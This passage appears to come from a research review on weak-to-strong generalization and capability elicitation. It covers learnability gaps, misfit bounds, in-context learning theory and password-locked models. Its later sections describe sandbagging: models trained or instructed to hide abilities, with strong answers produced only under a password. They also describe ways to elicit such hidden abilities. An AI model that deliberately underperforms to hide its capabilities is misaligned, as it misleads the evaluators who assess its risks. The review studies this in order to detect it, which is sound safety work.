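Smaller teachers can have advantages besides lower cost. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students may learn better from short solutions, and from solutions by smaller teachers, than from the long reasoning of large ones. The paper calls this the *small model learnability gap*. It proposes that this happens because small students learn better from text close to what they would write themselves than from very different text.

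*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports a similar pattern, although its experiments were not designed to test this. The researchers also trained students on LIMO, a curated set of high-quality long solutions. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of students trained on LIMO and students trained on correct solutions from the 1.5B teacher. The middle two tests contain olympiad problems and undergraduate science and mathematics.

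| Test | 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 7B student, LIMO | 14B student, 1.5B teacher | 14B student, LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.0 | 70.4 | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3 | 34.1 | 36.2 | 43.9 |
| Minerva | 39.7 | 30.9 | 38.2 | 31.3 |
| AMC | 62.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 52.5 |

The 7B student scored 5 to 15 points higher with the small teacher than with LIMO on all four tests, while the 14B student scored more than 7 points higher with LIMO on both sets of competition problems. The learnability gap would predict this, but the two sources also differ in their questions and number of solutions, and the 7B student was a specialist mathematics model.

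*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* proposes mixing sources as a remedy, combining either long and short solutions or solutions by large and small teachers. Both mixtures beat training on a single kind of solution on most measures. Bansal and colleagues had less success when they split a fixed budget between Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B. The mixture worked slightly better than either source alone for the 9B student, but worse for Gemma-7B and the 27B student. It covered 68.8% of the problems, compared with 70.7% for the 9B model's solutions alone, so some of the loss may have come from having fewer problems to learn from.

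The same experiments compare training a student on its own solutions with training it on a stronger model's. When both sets took equal compute to generate, Gemma2-9B did 2.0 to 3.8% better on MATH after training on its own solutions than on Gemma2-27B's. On GSM8K, it did 1.5% better with its own solutions under the small compute budget and no better under the large one. The student had three times as many of its own solutions to learn from, so the advantage could come from quantity, familiar wording, or both. Quantity was held constant when Llama2-70b trained on agreed answers. It scored 8 points higher with its own wording than with Llama2-7b's and 16 points higher than with Gemma-2b's, but no higher than with Mistral-7b's.

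## Theories of when a student can surpass its weak source

A student that fitted its weak teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake in them. A strong student can therefore outperform its teacher only if its predictions differ from some of the labels it was trained on.

The November 2025 forum post that calls the method "reverse distillation" compares training on a weaker model's examples to studying a textbook full of typos. Readers who expect grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught them. But a capable enough reader with enough pages could learn to predict the typos too. The post therefore predicts that the gain will vanish when the student is far stronger than the teacher and has unlimited labels. A theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain what stops the student from copying the mistakes before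 that point.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an exact answer for models that predict numbers. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher's labels, after training, the *misfit*, and prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

All three quantities are average squared differences. In an invented example, the task is to predict the solubility of two molecules, and the true value is 10 for both. The teacher predicts 9 and 13. The student represents the two molecules identically, so it has to predict the same value for both. The closest it can get to the teacher's labels is 11 for each.

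The teacher's error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, the student's error is 1, and the misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The student has removed four fifths of the error without seeing a true value. As a triangle, with each pair of predictions as a point:

```
W  teacher (9, 13)
|\
| \
|  \
2   √5
|    \
|     \
S---1---T
S  student (11, 11)     T  truth (10, 10)
```

All the student's possible predictions lie on the line through S and T. S is the point on that line nearest to W, so the angle at S is a right angle and the Pythagorean theorem gives 5 = 4 + 1.

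The proof replaces the line with any *convex* set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Start at S and move a small fraction t of the way towards T. The new point is still in the set, so it can't be closer to W than S is:

‖W − S‖² ≤ ‖W − S‖² − 2t⟨W − S, T − S⟩ + t²‖T − S‖²

Here ‖·‖² is an average squared difference and ⟨·,·⟩ is an average product. Cancelling, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨W − S, T − S⟩ ≤ 0, which means that the angle at S is at least 90 degrees. It follows that

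‖W − T‖² = ‖W − S‖² + ‖S − T‖² − 2⟨W − S, T − S⟩ ≥ ‖W − S‖² + ‖S − T‖²

and rearranging gives the inequality.

The student gains here because it cannot reproduce the teacher's errors. Extra flexibility can therefore make a student worse. If this student could tell the molecules apart and give them any two values, it would copy the teacher's answers of 9 and 13, and both the misfit and the gain would be zero.

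### What goes wrong without the assumptions

The proof assumes that the true values are among the predictions the student can make. If the true values were 10 and 14 instead, the teacher's 9 and 13 would have an error of 1, and the student's 11 and 11 would have an error of 5. The misfit would still be 4, but it would now be the amount by which the student's error exceeds the teacher's. Misfit alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it compares the student only with the teacher. Charikar and colleagues show that if the student's best available prediction has an error of ε, the bound loosens by a term of order √ε.

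It also matters that the student's set of possible answers is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two answers in it. If the true values are again 10 and 10, and the student can answer only (10, 10) or (8, 14), it picks (8, 14), which is closer to the teacher's (9, 13). Its error is then 10, twice the teacher's. If it could also give any mixture of the two, it would choose (8.6, 12.8), with an error of 4.9, just below the teacher's 5. A student that trains only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network satisfies the convexity condition. Fine-tuning a whole language model generally doesn't, although Charikar and colleagues found similar behaviour in some experiments with non-convex sets.

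The inequality also assumes that the student fits the teacher's labels as well as it can over all inputs. With a finite number of labels, the bound gains terms that shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of that number, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

The original result covers only squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The paper also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a mixture of k strong models, though this adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

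These corrections aren't negligible on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a large chemistry model on labels from eight smaller ones, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. All eight students had errors above the uncorrected bound, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17. The best student had an error of 1.07, compared with a bound of 0.90. The bound was still useful for choosing a teacher, since it was lowest for the best student.

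In the inequality, "strong" refers to the quality of the student's representation. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data for two artificial networks, the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one, so the two-layer network became the strong model and the eight-layer network became the weak one.

The inequality also leaves out how good the student was before training. Training on all of a 0.5B teacher's solutions made the 7B student worse at MATH, but the student still beat that teacher, so the result counts as weak-to-strong generalization.

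### Gains that need no hidden ability

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can outperform its teacher. The simplest involves *ridge regression*, which fits a linear formula while penalizing large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty λ is too small, the teacher fits the noise in its training labels. The student can compensate by applying its own penalty when it trains on the teacher's output.

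In this setting, the teacher's best penalty is λ* = σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of input features and n the number of training examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, λ* is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is 0.25 or more, no ridge student can beat the teacher, because the student can only shrink the teacher's coefficients further.

If the teacher's penalty is below 0.25, a student with more examples than features outperforms the teacher with any small enough positive penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and under some conditions no penalty works.

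*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher even without a penalty. The two share the same features and training rule, and whether the student does better depends only on how many weak labels it receives. A shortage of labels probably acts as a penalty, because it limits how much of the teacher the student can copy. An explicit penalty may still help, since *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that a ridge student's error can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's, which doesn't happen in linear regression without the penalty.

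In these examples the student knows nothing that the teacher doesn't, so beating the teacher is not enough to show that weak labels brought out a latent ability.

In Moniri and Hassani's second mechanism, pretraining does give the student an advantage, a feature that correlates with the truth. The benefit grows with the square of that correlation. The student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty, but only if its feature is good enough.

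Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism is the closest to elicitation. A task combines an easy, specialized skill with a hard, general one, as conversation in an unfamiliar language combines vocabulary with logical reasoning. The teacher learns only the vocabulary. The student already has the reasoning from pretraining and learns the vocabulary from the teacher. They prove that after one training step the student's weights contain both skills, which is weaker than proving that the student makes fewer errors. They also assume that the student has the hard skill from the start, and note that too much training on the teacher's labels could erase it.

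*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a narrower sense of "surpass", in which the student learns the taught feature and keeps knowledge of other tasks that the specialized teacher never had. The teacher's errors still limit the student's accuracy on the taught task.

### How a teacher can pass on what it never learned

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a student that learns hard features during weak supervision. The data resemble pictures cut into patches. A picture of a dog may contain an easy feature, such as a face, a hard one, such as a tail, or both. The weak model is linear and has to guess when a picture shows only the hard feature. When a picture shows both, the weak model labels it correctly because of the face, and the strong model can learn from that label to associate tails with dogs too.

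In their simulation, 40% of examples had only easy features, 30% had both and 30% had only hard ones. A teacher that gets the first two groups right and guesses on the third should score 85%, and theirs scored 85.1%. What the student learned depended on how many weak labels it received:

| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | It memorized the labels, and its test accuracy stayed close to the teacher's |
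| 2,000 | Its test accuracy eventually exceeded the teacher's, even though it went on fitting the labels |
| 20,000 | It became almost perfect early on, while still disagreeing with the wrong labels, and then got worse |

In the theory, the boundary between the first two outcomes depends on the number of labels times the square of the share of examples with both features. If that share halves, the student needs four times as many labels. For the third outcome, Oh and colleagues prove that the student succeeds early but only observe its later decline. The decline resembles what Burns and colleagues saw when large students trained for too long.

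Another experiment used modified images of handwritten digits, some darkened to make them hard. With 1,000 weak labels, the student scored 88.3% and the teacher 85.9%. With 2,500, the student led by only 0.7 points, but it is uncertain whether the lead really shrank, because scores varied by one to four points between runs and each size had only five runs.

If reasoning works similarly, a weak teacher's average accuracy matters less than whether the problems it gets right also contain something harder that the student can learn.

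### What pretraining contributes

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an impossibility result adapted from earlier work. In its setting, the correct label depends on a single hidden direction in a space of d dimensions, through a function with no linear or quadratic trend. A student with random initial weights starts with a correlation of about 1/√d with that direction, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If the number of training examples is only proportional to d, gradient descent can't amplify this correlation, even when every label is correct. The student therefore ends up worse than any teacher with a fixed positive correlation with the truth.

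Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is detectable and close enough to the one the task needs, the student starts in a region where even weak labels pull it towards the truth. The teacher's bias and the learning rate must also be small enough. Apart from a term that vanishes in high dimensions, the student's expected squared distance from the truth after T steps is then at most

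c·D₀ + (1 − c)·D_∞, with c = (1 − δμ/d)ᵀ and D_∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and δ sets the learning rate. μ measures the pull towards the truth, G measures the noise in the training steps, and φ measures the teacher's bias. As T grows, the weight moves from D₀ to D_∞. A lower learning rate shrinks the first part of D_∞ but does not change the part due to the teacher's bias.

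The bound shows that the student stays near the truth, but it shows that the student is nearer than its teacher only if the teacher lies outside the bound. The guaranteed region is also small, covering only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the truth for the three functions analyzed, although simulated students succeeded from about 50 degrees away.

They then tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive stages of pretraining. Each checkpoint learned from a 1B teacher model's judgments of which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. The first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints essentially failed to beat the teacher. Later ones did better, until performance levelled off.

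Success also correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could predict the relevant concepts from each checkpoint, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. Some of that correlation follows from the setup, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen checkpoints. The ridge results show that pretraining isn't necessary for every gain, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, but it's plausibly necessary for hard tasks.

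### Examples as evidence about the task

All these theories concern training, not prompts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats examples in a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. A model trained on many biographies can learn that a nationality often follows a name. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it can infer that pattern and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", a fact it had already learned in training.

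In simplified form, the probability of a task c after n examples is

p(c | examples) ∝ p(c) · p(example₁ | c) · … · p(exampleₙ | c)

Xie and colleagues prove that the correct task becomes the most likely one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more information about the task. In tests on artificial text, small models succeeded with patterns from pretraining but failed with new ones. In some settings, a few examples led to worse results than none, which the researchers attribute to the transitions.

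Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this *task recognition* and distinguish it from *task learning*, in which the model learns a new link between inputs and labels. To isolate recognition, they gave the examples random labels, so a film review could be labelled "positive" or "negative" regardless of its content. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, which the model could interpret only from the examples.

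On 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels was above chance even for models with 350 million weights, but it barely improved with larger models or more examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary labels improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when the labels were numbers as when they were the correct words. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different *attention heads*, the components that move information between parts of the text.

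Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive both processes from one Bayesian model of linear regression. The first few examples mainly change how much weight the model gives each known group of tasks. As examples accumulate, they gradually change the task itself until the model fits them. A few examples can therefore make the model perform worse by shifting weight to the wrong skill, before further examples correct the error.

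### What this predicts for weak generators

Suppose a solver initially assigns a 10% probability to the task "solve the problem and end with a number" and 90% to "reply as in a chat", and each exemplar is three times as probable under the first task as under the second. Four exemplars multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, from 1:9 to 9:1, which raises the first task's probability to 90%. If the solver answers 80% of questions correctly under the first task and 20% under the second, its accuracy rises from 26% to 74%.

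If every exemplar contains a wrong answer, each becomes less probable under both tasks. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the ratio is still three and the accuracy still 74%. Mistakes lower accuracy when they are more probable under a rival task than under the right one. Scattered arithmetic errors don't fit any rival task especially well, but consistently reversed answers fit the task "give the opposite answer". A solver could also infer that the writer is bad at mathematics and make similar mistakes.

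*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) fits this account. Random labels barely lowered accuracy across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, while the format, the set of possible labels and the kind of input text all mattered. Lin and Lee predict that wrong labels will hurt accuracy once there are enough of them for task learning to take over, and they observed this in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4.

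If exemplars only help the solver recognize the task, a weak generator matters only through how clearly its exemplars identify that task. If each exemplar were twice as probable under the right task as under the wrong one, instead of three times, four would raise accuracy to 58%, and seven would raise it above the 74% reached with four clearer exemplars. Accuracy could not exceed 80%, whoever wrote the exemplars. A solver that already gives the right task a probability of 98% scores 78.8% without exemplars, so they can add at most 1.2 points. This would explain why recent models often gain nothing from exemplars on standard mathematics tests.

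Task recognition can't explain the results where correct steps mattered a great deal, such as base-9 addition. Those look like task learning, where a weak generator's errors hurt the solver. The work of Pan and colleagues suggests that these errors hurt larger solvers more, because larger solvers learn more from the labels they see. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different analysis, in which larger models respond to more features of the examples, so noise distracts them more easily.

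A strong solver may also have firmer expectations about a familiar task, which would protect it from faulty examples. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of the two disturbances researchers had applied to their internal activity. Models that could do this without examples still learned from examples with swapped labels, but less well or more slowly than from correct ones. The theories don't settle whether better learning or firmer expectations has the larger effect, and experiments with faulty examples have produced evidence for each.

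### From labels to reasoning text

None of these theorems covers a weak model's written solutions. Charikar and colleagues, Moniri and Hassani, Yao and colleagues, and Lin and Lee analyse numerical predictions. Oh and colleagues analyse classification into two classes, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju's extension covers classification. Xie and colleagues' proof concerns a single token after each example, and Pan and colleagues tested only classification.

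Results about labels are hard to extend to solutions. In the solubility example, the student averaged two conflicting labels, but averaging two conflicting solutions doesn't produce a third that makes sense. Cross-entropy applies to each token of a solution, so one could try to bound the student's error token by token, but small errors add up. If a solution has 50 steps and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution is right 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%.

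Some recent theory does cover reasoning steps. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares learners that see only the final answer with learners that see every step. Learners that see only the final answer can make more mistakes as the reasoning gets longer, and the paper shows when seeing the steps removes that growth. This favours giving a student the teacher's full solutions rather than only its final answers, as long as the steps are right.

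*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies how mixing sources of worked examples affects learning. A small transformer had to compute whether the number of ones among k chosen bits was odd or even. When all the worked examples handled the bits in the same order, the number of examples the transformer needed hardly depended on k. When the order varied between examples, that number grew almost in proportion to k, though learning was still more efficient than without any steps. Pooling solutions from several weak models could similarly increase the number of examples a stronger model needs, even if every solution is correct.

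*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami, 2026) models reasoning as repeated refinement of an estimate. More steps improve the estimate if the model has had enough pretraining and the prompt contains enough information; otherwise, they stop helping or amplify the error. A weak model's uninformative exemplars might therefore do more harm to a solver that reasons at length. This is an extrapolation, since none of the three analyses includes a strong model that learns from a weaker one's faulty steps.

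## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

Llama2-70b's gain from Gemma-2b's solutions looks like elicitation, but nobody had independently measured what Llama2-70b could already do. Nearly every experiment with weak examples has this problem. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability in a model themselves.

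### How a password hides an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained a capable model to reproduce strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and the answers of a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. The strong answers usually came from a version of the same model tuned for the task. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. For mathematics, they trained a 7B DeepSeek math model to imitate Pythia-1B without the password.

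A *password-locked model* performs poorly by default, but anyone with the password can measure what it is able to do. The researchers then tried to raise its score without the password. One way to express the result is:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 42% after training without it, the training has recovered 32 of the 40 percentage points hidden by the lock, or 80%. The formula looks like PGR, but its ceiling shows what the existing weights can already do, because the password contains no information about how to solve the problem. PGR's ceiling comes from training the strong model on correct labels, which may teach it something new.

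### How many demonstrations it took

On three tasks (writing code, solving MATH problems and explaining the bug in a program), a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for code and mathematics. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little information and is easy to memorize.

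One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this is a very clear case of elicitation. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked ability in the others, and the effect transferred between mathematics and code. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, although transfer between MMLU subjects was uneven and the separate passwords locked the abilities less firmly.

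Correct demonstrations were not always enough to recover the hidden ability in full. On the bug explanations, the locked model never matched the score it got with the password when it trained on the reference explanations, however many it saw. It came very close when it trained on samples from the strong model it had learned to imitate. Greenblatt and colleagues think it could not fit the reference text well. GPT-3.5 similarly did much better with explanations that resembled its own.

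### Weaker demonstrations, or none

The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which was worse at the tasks than the locked models were with the password. The locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B but stayed below their own best accuracy, often far below it, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. This is weak-to-strong generalization, but the weak demonstrations brought out only part of an ability the models certainly had. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a low score after such training is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

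In one variant, a second password made the model imitate an intermediate model. When the researchers trained this version on the intermediate model's answers, it matched that model's accuracy faster and more closely than an ordinary locked model did. A model that can already imitate its weak source may therefore gain less from that source's examples.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good answers but someone can recognize them. In the simplest version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in code and bug explanations. It worked much less well on MATH, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B rarely writes a correct solution that training could reward. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has a 53% chance of getting none right in 640 attempts, while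 one that solves 5% gets about 32 right.

Briefly fine-tuning the stronger model on a few answers from the weaker Pythia-7B made later reinforcement learning much more effective. This worked best when the researchers stopped fine-tuning earlier than they would have based on accuracy on held-out problems.

Later researchers still test locked models, but often without demonstrations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Adjusting a model's internal activity along one direction recovered as much of the hidden ability as fine-tuning did. On a set of locked models released by other researchers, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B, and a random direction recovered almost nothing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural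 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a *prefill*, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's response. This recovers part of the hidden ability without examples or training.

Work on weak supervision of reasoning seldom tests models whose hidden ability is known. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) studies reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards that the model generates itself, but has no planted ability to score against. A closer follow-up, *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, uses a model instructed to underperform at olympiad mathematics and trains it on a smaller model's labels. The model's score rose, but mainly because training made it less likely to follow its instructions at all.

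### Labels from the model itself

If the ability is already there, an outside source may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label claims such as "this solution is correct" without any human labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for the set of labels that best predict one another:

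U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

For each claim xᵢ, the model's prompt contains the other claims with their labels, and P is the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ. The parameter α sets the weight of P relative to the penalty for contradictions. Without that penalty, the search could end up labeling every claim true.

Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test, and the reverse of each. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is logically consistent, and each label makes the other more likely. Choosing honesty and cheating is also logically consistent, but those labels don't fit a single idea of harmlessness, so they should score lower.

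The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The table compares models fine-tuned on labels from three sources (accuracy in percent).

| Task | Human or true labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
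| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The models were Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks, and they judged answers without writing any. Their own labels beat GPT-4o's on every task, even though GPT-4o had extensive training on human feedback. But the largest lead, on TruthfulQA, is unreliable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the contradiction check for this task grouped the answers by their true labels, which leaks information.

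Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were as accurate as the model's own but had randomly placed errors. These worked substantially worse in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels, including the mistakes, fit its understanding of the task better. A weaker model's mistakes may not fit the stronger model's understanding, so the accuracy of the weaker model's labels may be a poor predictor of how well they will work.

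The method can't find a concept that the model has no reason to consider. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. They also used it to build a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained on human labels, but it did worse in mathematics and coding.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods come close. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many true labels in the prompt. Since the labels were random, this part of the gain must come from the model recognizing the task. Feeding the model's predictions back in as new examples, with contradictions removed, recovered 83 to 100% of the gap. The researchers had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose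 to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

Fine-tuning on true labels improved by about ten points with roughly 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, while the unsupervised methods mostly stayed level or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned something new from the larger training runs.

A model's most prominent concept may also be the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked models to sort public statements by whether they were true, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. No method worked reliably with such distractions, with unbalanced data or with questions that have no answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherent labels as those that fit what the model learned in pretraining, which explains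 the successes and suggests why methods can sort by the wrong concept.

### From a test score to a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* an ability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the ability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. If R is the set of reasonable prompts, then for any prompt p in R:

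accuracy(p) ≤ ability = the highest accuracy of any prompt in R

Accuracy under any one prompt is therefore a lower bound on ability. Each better prompt for Llama2-70b raised the known minimum of its ability on GSM8K, and nothing shows that its best score, 64.1%, is the maximum. The bound holds only if the model gains nothing from lucky guesses. For example, a model that knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores 40% on average.

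When a solver fails with weak examples, the examples may have misled it, the grader may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format, or the solver may lack the ability. Researchers can check the first explanation by trying a better source's examples for the same questions, and the second by grading the answers by hand. They can also fine-tune the solver on a few good demonstrations, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats as a separate method from prompting that needs its own argument. If none of these checks reveals the ability, it is more likely to be absent, but this is still not certain, since the models trained on Llama-7B's answers had the ability and fell short anyway.

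A success shows elicitation only if the examples did not supply the method. The cleanest evidence comes from interventions that can't supply one, such as random labels or random noise. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that adding random noise to the weights of deliberately underperforming models can raise their scores. The amount of information needed can also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. *Bits That Count* applies the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues to real models and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

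By this standard, Llama2-70b's gain was probably mostly elicitation. It scored 56.5% with Gemma-2b's solutions, while Gemma-2b alone scored 25.2%, so on at least 31% of the test questions Llama2-70b was right and Gemma-2b was wrong. This does not quite rule out teaching, because Gemma-2b's wrong answers may often have come from arithmetic mistakes in a correct plan, which Llama2-70b could still have learned. Gemma-2b had also trained on GSM8K solutions, so Llama2-70b could have learned their layout from it.

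Conclusions are harder to draw when a weak solver improves with a strong model's examples, because those examples are more likely to contain a method the solver lacks. GPT-4's answers helped GPT-3.5 on MATH mainly when the examples resembled the test question, which suggests that the answers supplied methods. The gain is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3.5 already had those methods. A drop in performance is even weaker evidence about ability, since Llama2-7B did badly with GPT-3.5's explanations on questions it could answer much better with its own.

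### Whether planted limits are easier to remove

Tests on locked models may overstate how well elicitation works, because a limit that researchers add by fine-tuning could be shallower than one that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, and the training that planted the hidden ability also made that ability unusually prominent. The weak model that supplied the bad answers had been trained on the strong model's answers, which may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point than it would normally have. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports difficulty in training a model to have limits that survive even weak countermeasures.

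To test the objection, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, which was to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some models were locked from the start, while others learned the task first and were locked afterwards. The models locked from the start could still be unlocked with a small number of demonstrations, though they needed two to four times as much data as the others.

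Some limits of ordinary pretrained models are also easy to remove. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. But this shows only that some natural limits are shallow. An ability that no attempt could elicit would look the same as one the model lacks, so it would never be counted among the successes.

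The objection also applies mainly to the successes. If Llama-7B's demonstrations can't fully remove a limit that is unusually easy to remove, they will probably do no better on a natural limit that is harder to remove. One reason to doubt this is that a locked model has practiced writing weak answers, so it may copy a weak source more readily than an ordinary strong model would.

None of this carries over easily to exemplars in a prompt. In a comment on the forum post *paper stress testing capability elicitation by training*, one of the researchers explains that locked models should by definition ignore every prompt without the password, so they are not meant for studying prompting. The MMLU prompts already contained one correctly answered example, and the models still learned to answer badly. The researchers did not try to make the locks resist longer sets of exemplars, so a set that unlocked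 a model might only show that the lock was weak.
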